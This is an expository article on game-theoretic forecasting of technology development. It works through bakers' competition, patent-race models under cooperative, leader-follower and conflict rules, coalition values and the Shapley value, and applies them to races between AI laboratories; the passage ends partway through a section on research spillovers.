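# Game-theoretic models of technology development and what they can forecast about AI

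## What a game adds to a technology forecast

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Economists use it to study firms that share a market, and political scientists use it to study deterrence and arms control. Forecasters can also apply it to technology. A laboratory deciding how fast to build its next AI system has to consider rival laboratories and governments that might restrict it, and those rivals and governments are watching the laboratory too. A game-theoretic model describes these choices and is used to work out how fast, and in which direction, the technology will develop as a result. The approach has no single founding work and draws on economics, mathematics and engineering.

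In the more familiar kind of forecast, a forecaster fits a line to past measurements, such as the yearly cost of a unit of computing, and extends it. She does not need to know why the line has the shape it has, which is a strength because theories of technical progress are often wrong. But her forecast holds only as long as whatever produced the line continues, and that includes how much firms spend, what they keep secret and which risks they accept. If a treaty or a subsidy changes this behavior, she cannot tell from the line what will happen next.

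To make a strategic forecast, the forecaster writes down who chooses, among which options, in what order and with what aims. She then works out what they will choose and derives the curve from those choices. She can change a reward or a rule and solve the model again, which nobody can do with a fitted line. But she also has more ways to go wrong. If she misjudges what a laboratory wants, her curve will be wrong even if her algebra is correct.

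### The parts of a game

In an invented example, Ruth and Tom sell buns on the same square every Saturday. Each decides on Friday night how many trays to bake, without knowing the other's decision. They can bake half trays. Each tray earns 12 pounds after ingredients, minus one pound for every tray on the square.

Ruth and Tom are the *players*, the actors whose choices the model explains. A *strategy* is a player's complete plan of action, which here is just a number of trays. A *payoff* is the number that ranks an outcome for a player, here the day's profit. If Ruth brings $q_R$ trays and Tom brings $q_T$, Ruth's payoff is

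$$q_R\,(12 - q_R - q_T).$$

*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) defines a game by its players, the strategies available to each, and a function that gives every player a payoff for every combination of strategies.

Ruth's *best response* is the choice that gives her the highest payoff, given what Tom does. Here it is $q_R = (12 - q_T)/2$ trays. If Tom stays at home she brings 6 trays, and if he brings 4 she also brings 4. The same rule applies to Tom, with the roles swapped. When each brings 4 trays, neither baker can gain by changing alone. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which each player's choice is a best response to the others'. Together they bring 8 trays, each tray earns 4 pounds, and each baker earns 16 pounds.

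Tom and Ruth would both do better if they brought 3 trays each, earning 18 pounds apiece. But if Tom brings 3, Ruth earns the most by bringing 4.5, which gives her 20.25 pounds and cuts Tom's profit to 13.50. Tom has the same incentive to bring more. Mäler, in *Award ceremony speech*, presenting the 1994 economics prize to John Nash, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, gave trade wars and excessive pollution as larger-scale examples in which each party acts rationally but the result is irrational for all of them together.

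Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise among their options (a *mixed strategy*). A game may have several equilibria. If the town had two squares, each big enough for one baker, then "Ruth north, Tom south" and the reverse would both be equilibria, and a forecaster could not tell from the payoffs which to expect. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) reports that Nash discussed why real people would be at an equilibrium only in his thesis, where he gave two interpretations. Rational players who know the game can work out the equilibrium by reasoning, or large populations who play it repeatedly can gradually reach it through experience. Ruth and Tom can learn from playing every Saturday, but a handful of laboratories that develop a technology once have no such chance. A forecaster who applies the concept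 to them therefore relies mostly on their ability to reason their way to the equilibrium, which is a more demanding assumption.

When one player moves first, a Nash equilibrium can depend on a threat that the other player would not carry out. Suppose Ruth bakes on Thursday and Tom sees her trays before he starts. Tom's strategy is now a plan with a response to every number of trays she might bring. He could announce that if she brings more than 4, he will bring so many that buns earn nothing. If Ruth believes him, she does best to bring 4, he answers with 4, and neither gains by changing plans alone, so this too is a Nash equilibrium. But the threat is empty, because once Ruth has brought 6 trays, Tom earns 9 pounds by bringing 3 and nothing by carrying out the threat. Selten therefore required the players' plans to form a Nash equilibrium in what remains of the game from every point onwards,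 including points that play never reaches. Such an equilibrium is called *subgame-perfect*. The bakers' game has only one, in which Ruth brings 6 trays and Tom brings 3.

The last two terms describe how players react to one another. Efforts are *strategic substitutes* when more by one player makes the other want to do less, as with the bakers' trays. They are *strategic complements* when more by one makes the other want to do more, as is probably the case with arriving early. If Tom sets up at seven and catches the early customers, Ruth has more reason to be there at half past six.

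Whether the bakers' choices are substitutes or complements determines how much a shock changes total output. Suppose both bake on Friday again, and the town pays Ruth alone a subsidy of 3 pounds a tray. If Tom kept bringing 4 trays, Ruth would go from 4 to 5.5, raising the total from 8 to 9.5. But Tom cuts back, Ruth bakes still more, and they settle at 6 trays for Ruth and 3 for Tom, a total of 9. Tom's reaction cancels a third of the subsidy's direct effect on the total. With complements, his reaction would have added to that effect. Talk of an AI "race" usually assumes complements, so a forecaster has to check whether that assumption holds.

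### Three sets of rules

Changing the rules changes the forecast, even if the customers, the recipes and the bakers' wish for profit stay the same. We can sort the possible rules by asking whether the players can make binding agreements and, if they cannot, whether anyone commits to a choice before the others choose.

| Form | Do agreements bind? | Does anyone commit first? | Trays (Ruth, Tom) | Total | Profit (Ruth, Tom) |
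|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Yes | The joint plan settles it | 3, 3 | 6 | 18, 18 |
| Leader–follower | No | Yes, Ruth | 6, 3 | 9 | 18, 9 |
| Conflict | No | No | 4, 4 | 8 | 16, 16 |

In the *cooperative form*, players can make binding agreements, so they choose a joint plan and divide its gains. Six trays earn 36 pounds in total, the most the square can yield. The even split in the table is only one way to share this total.

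In the *leader–follower form*, also known as the Stackelberg form, one player commits to a choice first, and the others observe it and respond. The first player must be unable to reverse that choice. Given Tom's 3 trays, Ruth would rather have brought 4.5, and if she could still take some of hers home, Tom would have no reason to bring so few.

In the *conflict form*, players with partly or wholly opposed interests choose independently, and no agreement binds them. Game theorists usually classify both the leader–follower and conflict forms as "noncooperative". Distinguishing them is useful for forecasting because they give different numbers of trays.

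The word "cooperative" can mislead newcomers because it describes what a game's rules allow, not how the players behave. Nash called a game cooperative when the players can communicate and form coalitions "which will be enforced by an umpire". Harsanyi, in the seminar that Kuhn and colleagues published, likewise distinguished cooperative games by enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats. Neither definition requires goodwill, so a game can be cooperative even if two firms fight bitterly over the terms of a contract that will bind them both.

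A noncooperative game does not require hostility. Nash's paper ruled out communication, but later usage is less strict. In *Foundations of Non-Cooperative Games* (2012), the players may discuss joint plans beforehand, but they follow those plans only if doing so is rational for them when the time comes. The encyclopedia entry *Noncooperative Games* calls agreements that meet this condition self-enforcing.

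The bakers can limit their output without a contract. Suppose that they bake at the same time and expect to meet every Saturday indefinitely. Each brings 3 trays as long as both have always done so, and goes back to 4 permanently if either deviates. If Ruth brings 4.5 trays, she gains 2.25 pounds once and then loses 2 pounds every week. Keeping to 3 is her best response if money a week later is worth at least about 53 percent as much to her as money now. The square then holds 6 trays, the same as under a contract.

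Suppose a forecaster has counted trays for a year and found 8 every Saturday. Her trend forecast is 8, and she will be right as long as the rules and rewards stay the same. She can't work out from her counts what would happen if they changed. The number falls to 6 if the bakers gain a way to enforce a contract, and rises to 9 if Ruth gains a way to commit first.

Different games can also produce the same data, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to fit a game to data. A forecaster who counts 6 trays from Ruth and 3 from Tom can't tell from the counts whether Ruth is baking early or the town is paying her the subsidy. Yet a ban on early baking would bring the total back to 8 in the first case and change nothing in the second. So the forecaster needs evidence about the rules of the game: who can see what, who can commit, and who can enforce a promise.

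### Where the three forms came from

The example of the bakers is a version of the oldest model in the field. In 1838 the French economist Augustin Cournot analysed two sellers of spring water, each of whom chooses a quantity and takes the other's as given. In 1934 the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described a version in which one firm moves first, in *Marktform und Gleichgewicht* ("Market Structure and Equilibrium"). Neither had a general theory of games. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern supplied much of one in 1944 in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, half of which deals with coalitions and binding agreements. For conflicts of interest without such agreements, the book mainly covered two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. As Harsanyi remarked, these games have few applications outside the military field. Military agencies paid for much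 of the early research.

In papers published from 1950 to 1953, Nash distinguished cooperative from noncooperative games and defined an equilibrium for the noncooperative kind. By Harsanyi's account, most theorists kept working on cooperative games until the 1970s, when interest shifted to noncooperative ones. The shift came partly from Nash's 1951 suggestion to treat negotiation itself as a series of moves in a larger noncooperative game. With this approach, theorists might use a model to explain whether agreements can bind, instead of assuming an answer. Around 1980, economists applied noncooperative methods to innovation, with models of firms racing for a patent.

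Engineers also arrived at all three forms, by studying how teams design a product together. Several specialist teams design an aircraft, for example, and each controls some of its dimensions and judges the result by its own standards. Ghotbi (2013), in *Bi- and Multi Level Game Theoretic Approaches in Mechanical Design*, credits a 1983 paper by Vincent with first proposing to treat designers as players in a noncooperative game. Lewis and Mistree (1997), in *Collaborative, sequential, and isolated decisions in design*, compare approximate cooperation, sequential decisions and isolation. They object that most mathematical work on the subject assumed total cooperation among teams, which was rare in American industry. *Modeling interactions in multidisciplinary design* (1997) sets out to model how the teams really interact, partly in order to predict the resulting design.

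The fullest account is Kemper Lewis's doctoral thesis, *An Algorithm for Integrated Subsystem Embodiment and System Synthesis* (1997), which NASA issued. The teams it models all work for one company and fail to cooperate only because they lack information about each other. Cooperation is harder between rival laboratories or states, which may have all the information they need and still want different things.

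One of Lewis's small problems shows how much the rules of the game can matter. A propulsion team chooses between two and four engines, and an aerodynamics team chooses between two wing shapes. The propulsion team wants a range of 5,000 nautical miles, and the aerodynamics team wants a lift-to-drag ratio of 20. If they choose independently, at every combination one of them wants to switch, and Lewis records no solution. (By Nash's theorem, a solution exists in mixed strategies. With Lewis's numbers, each team chooses by tossing a fair coin.) If the propulsion team commits first, the aircraft misses the range target by 2,000 miles and the lift-to-drag target by 8. If the aerodynamics team commits first, it misses them by 1,000 miles and 6. Both teams therefore do better when the aerodynamics team commits first, so the propulsion team gains by waiting.

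Lewis modelled an aerodynamics team and a weights team designing an aircraft to the requirements of the Boeing 727-200. The take-off weight was about 196,600 pounds when the teams cooperated, 208,126 pounds when the weights team led, and 224,206 pounds when the aerodynamics team led. The real aircraft's take-off weight was 210,000 pounds. Only one of seven versions of the noncooperative game produced a design that met all the constraints. Lewis judged that the design with the weights team as leader came closest to the real 727. He noted that the model left out other disciplines, such as structures and controls, so the resemblance is weak evidence about how Boeing's teams dealt with one another.

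## Setting up a model and solving one race under three sets of rules

Lewis had to decide which teams to include, which dimensions of the aircraft each team controlled and what each team wanted before the rules could make any difference to the design. A forecaster of AI has to make the same kinds of decisions, but she has no finished machine to compare her model with. She has to specify who the players are, what counts as progress, how effort produces it, what each outcome is worth and what each player can observe. Any of these choices can change the dates she forecasts as much as a change of rules would.

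### Players, progress and effort

Modellers of AI competition usually treat either laboratories or states as the players. Gan (2026) models three competing laboratories in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two profit-maximising firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, though they think their results might also apply to the United States and China. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) examines the view that some state, typically the United States, should race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work people do.

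The players in a model should be whoever controls the speed of development. Laboratories divide their computing power between research and customers, so they are the natural players in a forecast of the next year or two. States can subsidise, forbid and sign treaties, so a forecast about those actions should include them as players. The usual danger is merging rivals into one player. A forecaster who treats "the United States" as a single player assumes that its laboratories follow a joint plan, and if they are racing one another, she will predict slower development than actually occurs. She makes the opposite mistake if she models laboratories that a government directs as separate players.

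A model can also treat rivals as a fixed risk instead of as players. *A Dynamic Game of R and D* (Reinganum 1982) describes earlier work by Morton Kamien and Nancy Schwartz in which a firm assumes a fixed chance each year that someone else will finish first, and plans its spending around that chance. Such a model is easier to solve and is probably good enough for a small firm that its rivals ignore. But the rivals in it cannot react, so a forecaster who uses it will misjudge any policy whose effect depends on how rivals react.

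The forecaster may not be able to treat the number of players as fixed either. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of research on competition and innovation, warns that market structure and innovation determine each other. A larger prize may attract more laboratories, and a model that fixes the number at three will leave them out.

The simplest way to model progress is as a single discovery that either has or has not happened. This keeps the algebra short and suits questions with a clear finish, such as when somebody will first build a certain kind of machine. But the basic version can't represent one competitor being ahead of another, so some models divide progress into steps. In *Dynamic R&D Competition*, Grossman and Shapiro (1987) study two firms that must complete two stages. They find that the leader works harder than the follower, and that both work harder if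 the follower catches up. A forecast based on a single discovery would miss these changes in effort.

The third option is a stock of capability that grows continuously with effort. Fudenberg and Koh calculate it by adding up each firm's past speeds. Gan uses an index that runs from 0, when AI systems can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, when they surpass human scientists in every field. A stock gives forecasters a whole curve to compare with measurements, but they have to choose its scale somewhat arbitrarily. On Gan's index, development at full speed takes about 15 months to reach 0.5 and about 3 more to reach 1. A forecaster who assumed at month 15 that the index rises at a constant rate would expect it to reach 1 at month 30, about a year too late.

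She also needs a rule that turns effort into progress. Fudenberg and Koh let each firm choose a speed between zero and one at no development cost, so only the fear of disaster can slow a firm down. Gan assumes diminishing returns, so quadrupling the computing power used for research doubles the pace. Better models also speed up research, tenfold by the end of the index, and installed computing power doubles every six months. Under these assumptions, a laboratory that halves its research share, from 50 to 25 percent of its computing power, finishes after 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is short because a slower laboratory reaches each later stage with more chips. If installed computing power stayed constant, Gan's formula would give about 25.5 months, so a forecaster who ignored the growth in chips would overestimate the delay.

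### What the outcomes are worth, and who sees what

Gilbert defines the incentive to innovate as the difference between a firm's profit if it invests in research and its profit if it does not. An established firm already earns something from its old product, and a new one reduces those earnings. Economists call this the replacement effect, and it can give the established firm less to gain than a newcomer. A forecaster who treats the new technology's entire revenue as the prize will therefore tend to overstate how much an established laboratory will invest in research.

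The runner-up's reward also affects how hard firms work. In Reinganum's model, every firm works harder when the innovator's payoff rises and eases off when the imitators' payoff rises. According to Gilbert's survey, more competition generally strengthens the incentive to innovate if only the inventor can use the invention and generally weakens it if others can use it too, though there are important exceptions. Whether competition speeds up AI therefore depends partly on whether the second laboratory to reach a capability can still sell it.

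Disaster is harder to value. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster ends both firms' profits but does not otherwise affect them, so a firm can lose only what it would have earned. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) treats disaster as a separate loss that every player suffers equally, and concludes that even an enormous loss does not deter anyone from deploying AGI.

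A simplified version shows how that can happen. Suppose that any deployment leads to disaster with probability $p$, in which case each laboratory loses $D$. Otherwise, the laboratory that deployed gets $V$ and the other gets nothing. If the rival will soon deploy anyway, a laboratory that deploys first expects $(1-p)V - pD$, and one that waits expects $-pD$. The difference is $(1-p)V$, which does not depend on $D$. But if the rival will wait as long as the laboratory does, waiting yields zero, and deploying has a negative expected payoff when $D$ is large enough.

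Tan contrasts his result with that of Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who find that mutual restraint is stable when the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. They model the choice before the race begins, whereas Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given. The two analyses therefore differ mainly about whether one side's restraint changes what the other side does, and less about how bad a disaster would be. Tan's cancellation of $D$ also requires the danger to be the same whoever deploys, so $D$ matters again if a more careful laboratory would lower $p$. The choice of set-up largely determines the forecast, so a forecaster needs evidence on both points before making it.

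The last choice is how much firms can see of one another's progress. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues study a race without disaster in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*. They find that when firms see their rivals' efforts only after a delay, a laggard has a reason to stay in, because it can catch up before the leader reacts. As the delay shrinks to zero, a tiny head start becomes enough to drive the laggard out. A forecaster who wrongly assumes that laboratories can see one another's unreleased models may therefore expect too much restraint or too little competition.

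### The memoryless patent race

The oldest of these models of innovation is also the easiest to solve. *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) credits the start of the literature on patent races to a work by Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz and to Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979). In the model, several identical firms pursue one discovery, and the first to make it takes the whole prize. A firm's spending sets its *hazard rate*, not the date of discovery. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the firm makes the discovery if nobody has made it yet. At a hazard rate of 0.5 a year, the chance on any given day is about 0.5/365. The chance over a whole year is 39 percent rather than 50, because the discovery can happen only once.

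If firms work independently, their hazard rates add up. With rates $h_1$ and $h_2$, the probability that nobody has succeeded by time $t$ is $e^{-(h_1+h_2)t}$, and the expected date of the discovery is

$$\frac{1}{h_1+h_2}.$$

Firm 1 wins with probability $h_1/(h_1+h_2)$. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) states the general rule that, with any number of firms, each firm's probability of winning is its hazard rate divided by the sum of all the firms' hazard rates.

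Economists call this kind of search *memoryless*. If the firms have failed for five years, the expected wait from then on is exactly what it was on the first day. Reinganum suggests a reading of this assumption: the firms have so little idea how far away the answer is that each further bit of knowledge is equally likely to be the one that brings success. It also makes the problem tractable, because with a constant prize and constant costs a firm has no reason to change its pace. In *Game of Variable Contributions to the Common Good under Uncertainty* (2019), two firms in such a race raise their effort to the equilibrium level at once and hold it there until the end. (Effort does rise over time in Reinganum's own version, where the project has a final date and the prize keeps its present value however late it comes.)

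Fudenberg and colleagues object that such a contest is not really a race, "because no firm can ever pull ahead". This objection is serious for AI because laboratories reuse their data, code and earlier models, so past work surely improves their chances. Studying that effect requires models in which progress accumulates. The memoryless race is still the best place to start, because readers can solve it with school algebra and see exactly where the rules enter the calculation.

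In Loury's model, firms pay a single sum for their research at the start. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980), a reply to Loury, has firms pay as they go and stop paying when one of them wins. The example below uses Lee and Wilde's version.

### Two laboratories

The numbers in this example are invented. Laboratory 1 chooses a yearly hazard rate $h_1$ and laboratory 2 chooses $h_2$. The winner gets 10 and the loser gets nothing. Working at rate $h$ costs $10h^2$ a year until one of them succeeds, so a laboratory that doubles its rate pays four times as much a year. Both discount the future at a rate of 0.1 a year, so money a year away is worth about a tenth less than money now.

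While the race is on, laboratory 1 gains $10h_1$ a year on average and spends $10h_1^2$. To get its payoff, we weight each moment by the chance that the race is still on and by the discount, and add up:

$$\pi_1=\int_0^\infty e^{-(0.1+h_1+h_2)t}\,(10h_1-10h_1^2)\,dt=\frac{10h_1(1-h_1)}{0.1+h_1+h_2}.$$

The payoff of laboratory 2 is the same with the labels swapped.

Start with the conflict form, in which both choose at the same time. Laboratory 1 takes $h_2$ as given and picks the $h_1$ at which a small change no longer helps. Setting the derivative of $\pi_1$ to zero gives the first-order condition

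$$(1-2h_1)(0.1+h_1+h_2)=h_1(1-h_1).$$

Dividing by the middle bracket and multiplying by 10 turns this into something easier to read:

$$20h_1=10-\pi_1.$$

The left side is the cost of a little more speed. The right side is the laboratory's gain from a discovery, which is the 10 it collects minus $\pi_1$, the value of the place in the race that it gives up. The laboratories are identical, so we look for an equilibrium in which both choose the same $h$. The condition becomes $3h^2-0.8h-0.1=0$, and the positive solution is $h=0.359$. The two rates add up to 0.719, so the expected wait is 1.39 years.

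Now let the two make a binding agreement. They maximise the sum of their payoffs, and how they divide it does not affect the pace. Because costs rise with the square of the rate, the cheapest way to reach any total is to split it equally, so they maximise $20h(1-h)/(0.1+2h)$. The condition is

$$20h=10-(\pi_1+\pi_2),$$

or $2h^2+0.2h-0.1=0$, which gives $h=0.179$ each and an expected wait of 2.79 years. Together the two laboratories now do about as much research as each does alone in the race.

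The only difference between the two conditions is $\pi_2$. A discovery by laboratory 1 also ends the race for laboratory 2, and laboratory 1 ignores that loss when it chooses for itself. Loury shows in his version that, with the number of firms fixed, firms that choose separately invest more than would be best for them jointly. *Distributional Competition* (2026) draws the contrast in terms of time, with a private firm valuing the whole prize and a planner valuing only how much sooner the discovery comes than rivals would have made it. "Best" here means best for the laboratories. Customers who want the discovery soon might prefer the race, and people whom the technology endangers might prefer a pace even slower than the laboratories would choose jointly.

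For the leader–follower form, let laboratory 1 go first. We solve backwards. Laboratory 2's first-order condition, solved for $h_2$, gives its best response

$$h_2=\sqrt{s(1+s)}-s,\qquad s=0.1+h_1.$$

If laboratory 1 does nothing, laboratory 2 chooses 0.232. If laboratory 1 chooses 0.359, so does laboratory 2, and this pair of choices is the equilibrium of the simultaneous game. Laboratory 2's best response keeps rising with $h_1$ but never exceeds 0.5. The efforts are therefore strategic complements, as talk of a race implies, but the reactions are mild and the laboratories do not push each other to ever higher speeds.

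Laboratory 1 knows this formula and puts it into its own payoff, which becomes $10h_1(1-h_1)/\sqrt{(0.1+h_1)(1.1+h_1)}$. The first-order condition is

$$\frac{1-2h_1}{h_1(1-h_1)}=\frac12\left(\frac{1}{0.1+h_1}+\frac{1}{1.1+h_1}\right).$$

There is no neat solution, but trial and error on a calculator gives $h_1=0.333$. Laboratory 2 responds by choosing $h_2=0.355$, and the expected wait is 1.45 years. Laboratory 1 uses its first move to go slower because laboratory 2 will then go slower too, whereas Ruth the baker used hers to bring more buns because Tom would then bring fewer.

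| Form | Yearly rates (lab 1, lab 2) | Payoffs (lab 1, lab 2) | Expected wait | Chance of discovery within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.179, 0.179 | 3.21, 3.21 | 2.79 years | 30% |
| Leader–follower | 0.333, 0.355 | 2.82, 2.91 | 1.45 years | 50% |
| Conflict | 0.359, 0.359 | 2.81, 2.81 | 1.39 years | 51% |

A forecaster who treats the two laboratories as one player gets the result in the top row. If they are in fact racing, her expected wait is twice as long as it should be, even if she is right about the technology. Confusing the lower two rows would change her forecast by only about three weeks, so who moves first matters little in this example.

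The last column shows why a single discovery date is weak evidence of which game the laboratories were playing. Waiting times in a memoryless race vary so much that the discovery has a 30 percent chance of coming within a year even under the joint plan, and a 12 percent chance of taking more than three years in the conflict form. A discovery after exactly one year would favour the conflict form over the joint plan by odds of only about 1.4 to 1.

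### How much the assumed numbers matter

Now suppose the prize is 20 and nothing else changes. The condition for the joint plan becomes $10h^2+h-1=0$, so each laboratory works at 0.270 and the expected wait falls from 2.79 to 1.85 years. With simultaneous choice, the condition becomes $15h^2-9h-1=0$, so each laboratory works at 0.696 and the wait falls from 1.39 to 0.72 years. With a leader, it falls to 0.77 years. The larger prize shortens the wait proportionally more in a race than under a joint plan. Under a joint plan, the laboratories will eventually collect the prize anyway, so a larger prize only increases what they lose by waiting. In a race, it also increases what each laboratory gains by finishing before the other.

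The dates therefore depend on the assumed prize as well as on the rules. A joint plan with a prize of 33 produces the same rates as a race for a prize of 10, so, as with the bakers' trays, a forecaster can't infer the rules from the effort alone. She would need a separate estimate of the prize, which is difficult to get for AI.

The discount rate, by contrast, affects the joint plan much more than the race. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.02 means that the laboratories care much more about the distant future. Under the joint plan, the expected wait almost doubles, from 2.79 to 5.52 years, because patient partners are willing to go slowly to save money. In the race, the wait rises only from 1.39 to 1.47 years, because the laboratories are driven mostly by the wish to be first. Replacing impatient managers with patient ones would therefore do little to slow the race.

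The next version of the race gives the loser part of the prize. If the winner received 10 and had to give 3.21 to the loser, two laboratories choosing independently would work at exactly the joint plan's pace. The payment equals the value of a place in the race under that plan, so the winner now pays for the harm it used to ignore. Tan proposes prize-sharing for a similar purpose, to weaken the incentive to deploy first. With an even split, however, each laboratory would rather let the other do the work. Both choose a rate of 0.1, and the expected wait is 5 years, much longer than they would choose together.

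Adding a third laboratory to the race for 10 raises each laboratory's effort from 0.359 to 0.409 and cuts the expected wait to 0.82 years. This agrees with Lee and Wilde and with Reinganum, who find that additional rivals make each firm work harder when the winner takes everything. Loury found that each firm invests less, and the difference comes from when the costs are paid. If each laboratory paid its $10h^2$ once, at the start, instead of every year, two laboratories would choose 0.351 each and three would choose 0.325. The expected wait would still fall, from 1.43 to 1.03 years, but only because there are more laboratories.

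Reinganum explains the reversal by when firms pay. A new rival lowers a firm's chance of winning in either case, but its effect on spending differs. If the firm has paid up front, its spending doesn't change, whereas if it pays as it goes, the rival also shortens the time for which it has to pay. She thinks running costs are the more realistic assumption, because firms can stop when they have lost. AI laboratories probably have a mixture of the two, since they can quickly stop renting chips but cannot easily recover the money they put into a data centre. So a forecaster who wants to know whether laboratories' efforts are complements may learn more from their contracts and balance sheets than from what their executives say about racing.

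The inputs to Gan's more elaborate model need the same scrutiny. In his illustrative calibration, three racing laboratories cover the whole index in 18 months, and a common rule on research shares, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, stretches this to 69. But Gan took both the 18 months and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then set the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would choose that pace. Of these two durations, only the 69 months is therefore a result of the model, and it depends on accepting the scenario. The model also puts some limit on what one can assume, since Gan finds that no strength of contest would lead laboratories to choose the full-speed pace if it covered the index in less than about 13 months.

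## The cooperative form: joint plans and the division of their gains

When the two laboratories in the last example made a binding agreement, the expected wait doubled to 2.79 years. Because they were identical, an even split of the payoff was the obvious choice. Most partners differ in what they contribute and in what they could earn elsewhere, and a bad division can then drive one of them away. If that happens, a forecaster who assumed a joint plan will have the wrong date.

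In the cooperative form, the modeler lists every possible group of players, called a *coalition*, and gives each one a value $v$, the total payoff its members can secure together. She then finds the joint plan with the highest total and asks whether the players can divide that total so that nobody leaves.

### Three owners and 90 to divide

In an invented example, A owns chips, B employs researchers and C holds data. Each is worth 0 alone. A and B together are worth 60, A and C 40, B and C 20, and all three 90, so the best plan is for all three to work together.

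A division is in the *core* if the whole 90 is distributed and no coalition could earn more on its own than its members receive. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) traces this definition to a 1959 work by Gillies. Here A and B must receive at least 60 between them, so C can have at most 30. By the same reasoning, B can have at most 50 and A at most 70. An equal split is in the core. Giving A 20, B 30 and C 40 is not, because A and B would receive 50 together and could earn 60 without C.

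The core usually contains many divisions. The *Shapley value* picks out a single one, based on what each player contributes. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Imagine that the three owners arrive in random order and each receives whatever their arrival adds:

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
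|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 50 | 40 |
| B, A, C | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| B, C, A | 70 | 0 | 20 |
| C, A, B | 40 | 50 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 70 | 20 | 0 |
| Average | 40 | 30 | 20 |

For $n$ players, Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley vector* gives the general formula

$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{(|S|-1)!\,(n-|S|)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S)-v(S\setminus\{i\})\bigr],$$

where the fraction is the share of orders in which player $i$ arrives just in time to complete coalition $S$.

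According to *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (2026), the Shapley value is the only rule with four properties. It pays out the whole total, treats equivalent players equally, and leaves everyone's payment unchanged when a player who contributes nothing joins. When two games are combined, it also pays each player the sum of their payments in the separate games. These properties are standards of fairness, but they don't guarantee that the division is stable.

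The division 40, 30, 20 lies in the core, since every pair receives more than it could make alone. But the forecaster has to check this, because the Shapley value is certain to lie in the core only in a *convex* game, where a player adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to a smaller one within it. This game isn't convex, because B adds 60 to A but only 50 to A and C. If A and B could make 80 together, the Shapley value would give C about 13, and A and B would do better to leave. They would stay if C accepted 10. Such failures can be small. *Cooperative Integer Programming Games* (2026) computes both concepts for 146 coalitions. The Shapley value lay outside the core in 28, but never by more than about a quarter of a percent of the coalition's value.

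Suppose instead that every pair is worth 70 and all three are still worth 90. For a split to be in the core, each pair must receive at least 70. Adding the three conditions counts every player twice, so the total would have to be at least 105, and the core is empty. If the owners split 90 equally, A and B can leave and make 35 each. C can then offer B 45 to switch partners, and A can respond by offering C more than the 25 C would keep. If a pair eventually settles, the partners produce 70 instead of 90. A forecaster who looked only at the best joint plan would then overestimate the total, and she can't tell from the values which owner will be left out.

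### Bargaining between two

With only two players, the question is how they share the gain over what each would get without a deal. Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem*, starts from a few general conditions, such as that the players waste nothing and that players in identical positions get the same. Only one division meets these conditions, the *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximises the product of the two players' gains. Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, also derives a solution from a noncooperative model of the negotiation.

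Suppose A and B bargain over their 60 without C, and A could otherwise rent out its chips for 20. If A gets $x$, the product of their gains is $(x-20)(60-x)$, which is highest at $x=40$. Each owner then gains 20 over its fallback. If a government closed the rental market, A and B would split the 60 evenly, which would shift 10 from A to B but wouldn't change what they build.

If the two laboratories don't agree on a joint plan, they race. The joint plan gives each of them only about 14 percent more than racing would, and fairly modest costs of negotiation and inspection would use up the gain.

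### A pact that leaves somebody out

The value of a coalition is a single number, which works for the three owners because an owner who is left out can do nothing to the others. In a race, what two partners can secure depends on what the third laboratory does. The three-laboratory race for a prize of 10 shows how much this matters. If two of them maximise their joint payoff while the third chooses for itself, the results are as follows:

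| Who agrees | Payoff of each member | Payoff of each outsider | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 1.82 | 0.82 years |
| Two laboratories | 1.92 | 2.15 | 0.99 years |
| All three | 2.32 | – | 2.19 years |

A pact between two laboratories delays the discovery by about two months and benefits the outsider more than the members, so each laboratory would like the other two to sign. But once all three have signed, a laboratory that leaves reduces its own payoff from 2.32 to 2.15, even if the other two keep their pact, so the full agreement is stable in this example. Gan likewise finds that one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. Whether an agreement covers every serious competitor is probably more important to a forecaster than how strict it is.

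### When joint research speeds a technology up

Agreement slowed these races because one laboratory's success was purely the others' loss. But research often helps rivals too, since they can copy results, hire away staff or read published papers. Economists call this a *spillover*, and if it is large enough, laboratories make faster progress together than separately.

d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, worked out how large. Two firms first choose how much research to do and then compete in the same market. Firm $i$'s research $x_i$ lowers its own unit cost by $x_i$ and its rival's by $\beta x_i$, where $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. In the second stage the firms behave like the two bakers, and firm $i$ sells

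$$q_i=\frac{(a-A)+(2-\beta)x_i+(2\beta-1)x_j}{3b},$$

where $a$ is the price at which demand dries up, $A$ is the unit cost before any research and $b$ is how fast the price falls as sales rise.

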